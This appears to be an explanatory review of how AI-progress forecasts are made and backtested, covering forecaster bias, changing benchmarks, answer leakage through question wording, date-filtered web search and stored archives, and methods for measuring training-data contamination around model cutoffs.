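Most of this record is about human forecasters, and there is much less evidence about AI forecasters. In the spring of 2026, Wu and colleagues asked models when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, then 79.6%, would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top human forecasters and the best AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, although the AI forecasters now match the top humans on ordinary questions. As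 an example, he writes that in the summer of 2026 these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

### Whether the 5% event happened

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved before 2026. On 20 November, the day after Alexander published his article, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of the seven. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs within a day.

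Alexander must have had an earlier result in mind. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Alexander doesn't quote the 5% question, and questions on this subject differ a lot.

| Question | Forecast | Effect of the 2026 proofs |
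|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Problem in 2026 (Alexander's summary) | 5% | Yes, in the ordinary sense |
| AI solves one or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute recognizes the solution (expert panel) | About 20% by 2030 | Undecided until at least September 2028 |
| AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it (Metaculus) | Median date of December 2035 | Not yet, and perhaps not at all |

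The second question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes a solution only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030.

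A low forecast for 2027 on the LEAP question thus reflects the waiting period more than doubt about AI. Todd calls his forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". If that was his answer to the LEAP question, it was probably too high, since the question will almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027. Even 2030 is uncertain, because the Clay Institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

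*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires the AI to work alone. Alpöge worked with Claude, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes its result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI. Another difficulty is that the Navier–Stokes result, according to Scientific American, solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it but relies on an element that many experts do not regard as part of the problem.

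The Riemann proof has no such loophole. Unless the 5% question required official recognition or an AI working alone, it should resolve as "yes".

### One surprise and a run of surprises

Alexander notes that some experts see no general problem with AI forecasts. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single surprise can't show that the forecast was wrong. People also tend to remember the surprises and forget the events that were given a low chance and didn't happen. For example, 73 Metaculus forecasters answering clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 1% chance that an AI would do so by the end of June 2025, and none did. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve one of these problems in 2025.

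A single surprising event is still evidence about which forecaster to trust. If one forecaster gave the event a 5% chance and another gave it 30%, it was six times as likely under the second forecast. After the event happens, someone who had favored the first forecaster by 10 to 1 should favor them by only 10 to 6.

Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias. If a forecaster's medians are right, results should exceed them about half the time. In the 2025 survey, five of the six measures of AI capability and revenue came in above the median forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased and the measures independent, at least five of six would do so 11% of the time. Todd compares typical forecasts with results for FrontierMath, a programming benchmark, the METR time horizon, revenue, and the share of work done with AI help. All five results were higher than forecast, which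 would happen about 3% of the time under the same assumptions.

These figures overstate the evidence because one better model can raise several measures at once. Todd's October comparison is also uneven, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in April but can't be shown to be too high until December.

Even so, the pattern can help correct forecasts. A forecaster should widen its ranges if its errors went both ways, and also move its central estimate if they mostly went one way. Todd attributes his early errors partly to giving too little weight to a faster trend that had begun in 2024, and says his later forecasts were better. But forecasters can also correct too far, as the FrontierMath forecasts after o3 show.

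### Measures that change

Forecasts can also turn out wrong because the measure changes. The maintainers of the OSWorld benchmark altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later revised the year's best score from 66.3% to 72.6%. With that revision, the median forecast of 60% went from about 6 points too low to about 13. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company dropped that category during the year, so the question had no answer.

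In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data on 62 AI systems. Seven of them had scores on both the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon benchmark. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the new scores against those of the old and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, an eightfold rise on the old version corresponds to a rise by a factor of 8^1.206, or about 12, on the new one. A correct forecast of an eightfold rise on the old version would therefore appear about a third too low if it were scored on the new one.

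Saturation distorts forecasts too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant α sets how steeply the score rises. If α is 1 and capability starts three units below the benchmark's difficulty and grows steadily by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A straight line through the first two scores predicts 19% for the third year, which is too low, while one through 50% and 73% predicts 96% for the next year, which is too high.

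Ho and colleagues used this formula to combine 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, so a forecast can continue after any single benchmark saturates. They then fitted a straight line to the best models' capabilities up to September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The resulting forecast was slightly too low, probably because labs had begun training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose September 2024 as a hard case, so this test doesn't show how often such forecasts fail. A strict backtest would also fit the scale using only scores available in September 2024, since later scores can change the capability estimates for older models.

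Changes in the pace of AI progress are hard to detect early. On simulated data, one method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

A forecaster might do better by using the causes of progress, such as training compute, but much of the data on them is missing. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every 2026 closed release in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. This suggests that outsiders can hardly use the latest closed models to test a forecast that links compute to time horizons, though Costa's sample is not a complete list of models.

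Question writers can prevent some of these problems by specifying the benchmark version, who will run it, what tools and budget they will use, and what happens if the maintainers revise or retire it. For the time-horizon question, they could also require METR to run several of the same models on both versions, so that forecasters and evaluators can convert results between them.

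## How questions and search results reveal the future

In a backtest, the fact that a question has already resolved can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to meeting a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

Real datasets contain questions whose early resolution reveals the answer. In 2024, Halawi and co-authors collected questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could not have resolved to "no" until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". Early resolution can also reveal a "no". A 2021 question asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no".

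Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and co-authors, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. If a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.200 on ordinary questions and answers all the trivial ones perfectly, its overall score improves to 0.192 when 3.8% of the questions are trivial and to 0.180 when 10% are. Even the smaller improvement is about as large as the 0.009 gap between Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues found in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*.

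A forecaster can exploit the shortcut only if it recognizes that it is in a backtest or learns the pattern from similar questions. Paleka and colleagues show that the datasets allowed this, but not that any published forecaster did it.

The remedy is to keep only questions that would be settled by now whatever the answer. A backtest with an as-of date of January 2024 can include the question of whether any model will pass 90% on a benchmark by the end of 2025. It can't include the same question with a deadline of 2030, even if a model has already passed 90%. This leaves fewer questions, and none with long horizons.

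### Questions written from later news

Few old forecasting questions exist on any one subject, so some researchers have language models write new ones from news articles. Daily Oracle, a dataset made this way, includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

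They also measured how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any documents. It answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly, where chance was 50%, and up to 80% of the questions with four options, where chance was 25%. The model predates the events, so it must have used patterns in the questions. The same method scored only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting site.

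Any test builder can run this check cheaply. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned the old GPT-3.5-turbo on their idea pairs.

Better question-writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the four-option questions with a newer model and better prompts, the classifier still scored 55%. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report a much cruder leak in another dataset, OpenForesight. Over 40% of the questions selected for it contained the text of the answer before the dataset's builders edited them.

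### What quietly failed

News coverage also affects which questions are missing. If a company shuts down in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so a question writer working from those articles is unlikely to ask about its revenue for autumn 2025. Someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster that question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

In finance this is called survivorship bias. Suppose 80 of 100 investment funds return 7% a year, while the other 20 lose 5% and close. The average return is 4.6%, but an analyst who starts from a list of funds that still exist will calculate 7%.

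A backtest on AI research can go wrong in the same way if its author picks methods that later became famous. Suppose researchers introduced 200 methods in 2023 and the field adopted 10 of them. In 2026, someone builds a test from the 10 successes and 10 well-known failures.

| Forecast for every method | Brier score on all 200 | Brier score on the chosen 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of adoption | 0.048 | 0.453 |
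| 50% chance of adoption | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On the chosen 20, the forecaster that knew the true rate of adoption scores worse than one that assumes somebody must have a reason for asking about each method. That assumption would be useless to a lab looking at this month's papers. The author could avoid this problem by drawing methods at random from a list made in 2023, such as a conference's proceedings.

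Choosing benchmarks from a list of those still in use in 2026 also creates survivorship bias, because the list leaves out benchmarks that models saturated within months and those that nobody adopted. Forecasters that extend slow, steady trends will look better on the benchmarks that remain. Taking the list from the technical reports of 2024 models instead would restore many of the missing ones.

Summaries can also leak the answer. If a language model reads a whole paper and then describes two of its methods, it may call the method that did better "robust" or explain it more fully, even when told to leave out the results. The research questions that Wang, Jiang and colleagues derived from 2025 papers had a related flaw. A summary based on a proposal written before the experiments can't leak their results.

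### Records that changed later

Even a correctly dated record may contain numbers that were revised later. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures. If a trading strategy is tested on the year 2000 with the revised earnings, it uses information that no investor had at the time.

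Research papers change in similar ways. Authors may add experiments a year after posting the first version, or note that a later method beat theirs. A literature search limited to papers from before June 2024, like the one Wen and colleagues used, therefore needs the version of each paper that existed then. A paper's current citation count reveals more about the future, because it directly measures how influential the paper became. Preprint servers usually keep dated copies of every version, so finding the earlier text is fairly easy. Testers have to recalculate citation counts using only papers from before the as-of date.

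### Searching the web of the past

Search engines can limit results by date, and many backtests have relied on this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested how well this filtering works. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they asked Google for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100. A language model rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

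| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

These percentages are approximate because the model's ratings exactly matched human ratings on only 76% of 134 sampled pages, but the examples are clear. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

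A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. One question from 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Pages retrieved for older as-of dates are more likely to contain later information because they have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages for 2021 questions did, compared with 27% for 2025 questions. Leakage is therefore worst in the backtests with the longest horizons, which would be the most useful for forecasting research directions.

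To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major clues or the answer. A real search would mix leaked pages with dozens of clean ones, so the effect could be smaller. As a rough guide, if 41% of the questions in a backtest scored 0.108 and the rest scored 0.242, the average would be 0.187. A forecaster that barely beats a constant forecast of 0.5 would then appear to beat it by 25%.

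*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about past events. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 when they could search the web freely, and 25 to 37 points lower when a filter removed pages with later information. On a question about the highest price of Apple's stock on 23 January 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three attempts without the filter, but its three answers with the filter were between $250.90 and $252.40.

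Pages of stock prices are especially hard to date because their address stays the same while the table grows. Benchmark leaderboards have the same problem. A leaderboard created in 2022 may now list the best scores of 2026.

### Rankings that reflect later events

Even if a search engine could exclude every page written or edited after the as-of date, its ranking might still leak later information, because engineers built and trained the ranking system after that date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal" limited to early 2022 returned a fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer, among the top five results. Such examples are strong hints rather than proof, because nobody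 can rerun the 2022 search engine to check what it would have returned.

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In the summer of 2017 it was one of many papers on attention, but a search for "attention" in papers from 2017 will now probably put it at or near the top. A forecaster that has to guess which of those papers will matter could pick the first result.

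Plain keyword search avoids most of this. It ranks a page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. If the collection contains only older pages, the ranking doesn't depend on later events. However, keyword search misses pages that express the same idea in other words. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using an older embedding model (one that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings), although this too may give worse results than current search.

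### How filters distort the evidence

Filtering out pages that reveal the answer can distort the test in either direction. Chai and colleagues gave their filter the question and its correct answer so that it could recognize leaks. When the question was whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, the filter blocked an article from two days before the announcement because its critic had correctly predicted the nomination. If the film had missed out, the filter would have been much less likely to block the same article.

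A filter like this tends to remove forecasts that turned out right and leave those that turned out wrong. Suppose seven of ten critics predict a nomination and the film gets one. If the filter removes four of those seven articles, the forecaster is left with three articles on each side and looks worse than it is. The filter blocked 55 pages in a sample of 150 that the model tried to read, and 14 of those 55 were safe.

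Chai and colleagues argue that blocking too many pages is safer than blocking too few. A forecaster that finds one leaked answer no longer needs to forecast, while one that loses a legitimate page can usually find another. In the Oscar case, the forecaster found other critics' predictions. But their tool returned an "access restricted" message for blocked pages, and a forecaster might learn to treat that message as a sign that the page had been right.

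Paleka and colleagues describe how filtering articles can make forecasters look better than they are. Suppose a 2024 article wrongly predicted that a training method would work at large scale, and its author added a correction in 2025. If a filter removes the whole article, the forecaster being tested never sees the wrong prediction, which a forecaster working in 2024 would have read and might have believed.

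Wang, Wang and Deng screen pages with a language model that checks only whether the text was public before the as-of date. They hide the question and the answer from this model so that its screening doesn't tilt the evidence toward or away from the outcome. The model withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages, and the forecaster gets the same error message for a withheld page as for one that fails to load. A more careful review of a sample of 3,087 pages found that the model had let through 14 that contained later information.

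Even when few search results leak later facts, a forecaster that reads many results can easily see one. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37% of 10,000 search results still stated a later fact after filtering. If leaks were independent, a forecaster that saw 100 results would have a 75% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9863¹⁰⁰). The real risk is lower because many of those facts would have nothing to do with the question, and leaks probably cluster on certain questions.

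### Stored pages

Searching only copies of pages saved before the as-of date is safer. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays the news day by day, found problems with search services' date filters and used a stored collection of 7.36 million articles instead.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket against a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each question has its own as-of date, usually the last day of the archive, and the database returns only material posted before that date. The researchers ran nine small open models on 216 questions, with and without the archive. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

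That improvement is probably overstated because of how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. They had a language model check whether the archive supported the correct answer, and kept only questions with strong support. This creates survivorship bias by leaving out questions on which Reddit users were mostly wrong or had little to say. Even so, the archive sometimes made forecasts worse. On questions about which song would reach number one, most of which resolved "no", the models often mistook fans' enthusiasm for evidence.

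The company FutureSearch uses research agents to save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about each question at the time of the forecast, according to its *Backtesting with LLMs*. Later forecasters can search only those pages. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Bench to the Future* and found results comparable to those of live forecasts. Liptay and colleagues then used it for 1,417 questions from October 2025, after removing any whose outcome people could have known before the question was posed.

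| Test | Stored pages | How search ranks them | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | 2025 embedding model | Resolved markets where the archive supported the outcome |
| Liptay and colleagues | About 10,100 web pages per question | Order of a live Google search | Written before the outcomes |
| Wang, Wang and Deng | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles | Keywords | Events pending on the as-of date, though some writers could see the outcomes |

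The Google ranking is a weakness in the second test because the order of the results can reflect what became important later, even when the pages are old. The embedding model that Ye and colleagues used is less likely to cause this problem because it predates most of their as-of dates.

Wang, Wang and Deng also show that a forecaster may lose little accuracy by using only stored pages. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of 0.209 without search, 0.180 with their archive and 0.173 when it could also search the screened web. The archive did less well on technology questions, because its news pages often omit company announcements. An archive for AI research would need those announcements, along with papers, code and leaderboards.

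Using stored pages takes planning and money. FutureSearch has to collect its pages while a question is still open, so it can't later add an as-of date it didn't plan for. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that running a forecaster over the 1,907 questions in its third set costs about $2,000. The questions also become unusable for newer models that already know the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues could not test Claude Opus 4.7 on their October 2025 questions because its training data ran to January 2026 and it showed knowledge of the outcomes.

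### Training cutoffs and release dates

To choose questions that a model's training data can't answer, testers need a reliable date for when that data ends. Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, so a cutoff doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, and the examples of good answers used to train the model afterwards can be months newer. Some developers don't publish a cutoff.

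Paleka and colleagues looked for knowledge of later events in a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the prompt first stated that the model's cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The meeting was officially announced only a week beforehand, after the stated cutoff. But as Paleka and colleagues note, in October the press had already discussed a possible November visit, so the answer might have been a guess.

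A model's release date is a safer bound on what it knows than its training cutoff, because developers rarely change a model's weights after releasing it under a fixed version name. But they can still change the instructions that a chat product adds to every conversation. The Claude app's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A tester can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model through its API, with instructions that don't mention later events.

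Starting the test period at a model's release date is safer than starting it at the training cutoff, but leaves much less time to test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026 and came out in September. A backtest run in early December can cover about five months if it starts at the cutoff, but three at most if it starts at the release. Wang, Wang and Deng used an as-of date of 1 July 2026, before the release of seven of the eight models they tested with search, and had to estimate the cutoffs of several. They point out that without search, even the best model did only modestly better than a constant forecast of 0.5. This makes it unlikely that any model knew most of the outcomes, though a model could still have known a few.

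Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. But developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that the buffer often extends to the release date. Whichever date a tester uses, a current model is too new to backtest on which methods the field adopts over a year. FutureSearch notes that testing a forecaster on events from a year or more ago would require the previous generation of models, which it considers drastically worse.

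## How a model's training data inflates a backtest

Even if every search result is correctly dated, a forecaster's language model may have been trained on later text that reveals the outcome. That text doesn't need to contain the test question. Suppose a backtest includes the question, as of January 2024, of whether most labs will switch to a new optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights) within a year. If the model was trained on text up to mid-2025, its training data may not include this question, but it probably includes thousands of training scripts from 2024 and 2025 that show which optimizer people were using.

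*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces leakage to text written after the as-of date but before the training cutoff. The events that decide the outcome also affect what people write in that period, so a search of the training data for copies of the test questions can miss the leakage entirely.

### Why the usual check fails

Testers usually look for this problem by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it did better on the earlier ones, they suspect contamination. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on questions the models should not have been able to memorize. They used market questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. To account for differences in difficulty,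 they measured how much each forecast's Brier score improved on the crowd's for the same question.

Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have flagged all four. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to recency. Training data that ends in December contains a lot of information about the situation in January, but much of it is out of date by July.

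The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When the researchers used that period, March to July 2026, for all five models, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

This experiment relies on the documented cutoffs. If GPT-5's training data ran a few months past its documented cutoff of September 2024, some of its earlier questions could have leaked, and its gap would still vanish in a period that starts in March 2026. But the case against the check doesn't depend on this experiment. Let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Then:

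m(g) = h(g) − L(g)

The measured error m equals h − L, where h is the honest error (what the model would score using only legitimate information) and L is the reduction due to leakage. Honest error depends on both skill and recency. After the training cutoff, L is zero, so m equals h. Before the cutoff, the tester can measure only h − L, not h or L separately.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. At least three explanations fit:

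| Explanation | Honest error before the cutoff | Leakage | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knew more about the earlier period | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The model had memorized some outcomes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| It had memorized more, but the earlier questions were harder | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of the 0.15 but doesn't show how much leakage contributed to it. Zhang and Stadie prove that, from the scores alone, leakage could be anything from 0 to 1 − m, or 0.85 here. The upper end is unrealistic because the honest forecasts would have to be completely confident and always wrong. A tester who assumes that the honest model does at least as well as a constant forecast of 0.5 can lower the upper limit to 0.10 but can't rule out zero. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, since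 the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

### What a partial memory is worth

A model may have only a vague memory of an outcome. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a pull on the forecast. If H is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (0 or 1) and w is the share of the distance that leaked information moves the forecast toward the outcome, then the actual forecast P is:

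P = (1 − w)H + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so the squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest one. Leakage therefore removes this fraction of the error:

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without memory of the outcome, the event happens, and the weight w on the remembered outcome is 0.5. The forecast rises to 0.7 and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. This is 75% of the reduction that full memory would give. A w of 0.3 gives 51% of that reduction, and a w of 0.1 gives 19%.

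The benefit also depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. With an honest forecast of 0.9 and the same w of 0.5, the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, a saving 36 times smaller than in the first case. Leakage therefore matters most when the outcome was a surprise, as many AI milestones were. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given a breakthrough a 5% chance, and a faint memory with a w of 0.3 raises this to 33.5%. The error falls from 0.90 to 0.44. A forecast of 33.5% still looks cautious, so a reader would probably not suspect that the model had seen the answer.

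The formula assumes that leaked information makes the forecast more accurate. Some leaked information could mislead, such as early reports of a result that later failed to replicate.

### Planting leakage on purpose

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula and their methods of measuring leakage by deliberately leaking answers into a model's training data. They continued training two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it gained the recent background without the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each question's document to appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

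The Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one copy of a document, about 0.04 with 16 copies and 0.063 with 64 copies. Questions with no document showed no effect. As the formula predicts, leakage helped most where the error without leakage was large. With 64 copies, the improvement grew from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

However, when the formula used a single w for every question, it overestimated the improvement on the hardest ones. The implied w was about 0.5 on the easier questions and only 0.16 on the hardest fifth. The model moved less toward answers it would otherwise have considered very unlikely, so leakage may inflate scores on very surprising outcomes less than a single w would suggest.

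### The jump at the cutoff

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as a known training cutoff. One method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that forecast error would change smoothly over time without leakage. The model can only have memorized outcomes from before the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there is a sign of leakage.

Suppose a model's error rises steadily by 0.005 a month because its knowledge is going out of date. The error reaches 0.150 just before the cutoff and jumps to 0.180 just after it. It averages 0.135 over the six months before the cutoff and 0.195 over the six months after. The usual check, which compares these averages, would give a gap of 0.060. The jump accounts for only 0.030 of that, and outdated knowledge accounts for the other half.

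In the planted test, the copy trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. There was no significant jump 120 days earlier. The method therefore located the leakage correctly but overstated its size, since the true improvement averaged 0.024 per question. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the model toward "no" on every question. This bias worsened its scores after the cutoff, where more of the answers were "yes", and so widened the jump.

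The jump can also underestimate leakage, because events from the last weeks before a cutoff have had little time to appear in the training data, and some events after it were nearly certain beforehand. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff, and the training data may contain much more about outcomes from a year earlier.

A tester who distrusts a model's documented training cutoff can estimate the actual date from the model's answers. *FinCutBench* (2026) does this for financial knowledge by measuring accuracy month by month and finding where it declines.

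AI research has plenty of dated results for this method, but the test needs many of them close to the cutoff. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a tester needs about 700 independent questions on each side of the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 0.03 in the mean squared error. A major conference deadline near the cutoff may also suddenly change the mix of papers, and therefore the difficulty of the questions.

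### Comparison with a clean model

Another way to measure leakage is to compare the model with a control model that can't have seen the outcomes. The control doesn't have to be equally good. The assumption is that, without leakage, both models' errors would change by the same amount between the earlier and later questions. This method is called difference-in-differences:

Leakage = target's change in error − control's change in error

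Suppose the target's error rises from 0.14 on the earlier questions to 0.20 on the later ones, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.22. The increases are 0.06 and 0.03. The difference between them, 0.03, is the leakage, and adding it to the target's 0.14 gives a corrected error of 0.17 on the earlier questions.

The leakage estimate depends heavily on the control model. A weak control may benefit so little from recent knowledge that its error hardly changes, and the method then counts the effect of the target's recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for a Qwen3.5 model, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

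A good control is especially hard to find for AI research, because a model with an older cutoff also lacks the newest methods and may lose accuracy at a different rate. A lab that can train models could make its own control by copying the planted test. It would train one copy of a model on recent papers and another on the same papers with the results removed. The difference between the two copies' scores on those papers' experiments would show how much reading the results helps.

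### Results on recent models

Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to several models from 2025 and 2026. For the tests at a model's own cutoff, they combined the two methods. They compared the target's change with a control's change over the 90 days on either side of the cutoff. The last column shows the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Test | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable effect |
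|---|---|---|
| Four models at their own cutoffs, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls | −0.051 to +0.034, none significant | 0.053 to 0.111 |
| Five models before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control | −0.034 to +0.020, none significantly positive | 0.046 to 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 at its own cutoff, compared with older OpenAI models' live forecasts | +0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) | Not given |

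The first two rows are weak evidence that the models were free of leakage. In the planted test, the true improvement averaged 0.024, which is less than any of these tests could reliably detect. Qwen3.5's documentation also gives its cutoff only as 2026, so July 2025 probably falls inside its training period. Leakage that affected both sides equally would not show up.

The third row is the best evidence of leakage in a recent model. Its controls are archived ForecastBench forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes existed, so they can't contain leakage. The controls in the first row had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorized some of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, which may be why the estimate for GPT-5.5 in that row is only 0.034. But the larger estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The researchers also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where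 no cutoff existed, so the method has some error that its interval doesn't capture.

Older models showed clearer leakage on programming problems from dated contests. GPT-4o's success rate showed a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's showed a jump of 9.5 points at its own. Neither showed a significant jump at the other dates tested.

### The paraphrase check

A tester who has neither a usable cutoff nor a control can still get a hint of leakage by asking each question in several wordings. The tester averages the answers to reduce the effect of wording, then checks whether the forecasts are systematically not extreme enough. A well-calibrated model's errors can't be predicted from its forecasts, but when a model partly remembers the outcomes, those outcomes tend to be more extreme than its forecasts.

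Take a set of questions with honest forecasts of 0.5, half of which resolve "yes". With a w of 0.5, the model says 0.75 for every event that happens and 0.25 for every event that doesn't. The remaining errors, outcome minus forecast, are +0.25 and −0.25, so high forecasts go with positive errors. The covariance between forecast and error is 0.0625. In general:

Covariance = w(1 − w) × average of H(1 − H)

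This is zero both when w is 0 and when w is 1. A model that remembers every outcome perfectly forecasts exactly 0 or 1 and makes no errors, so the check can't detect the worst leakage. The jump at the cutoff is largest in that case, so Zhang and Stadie suggest using both measures.

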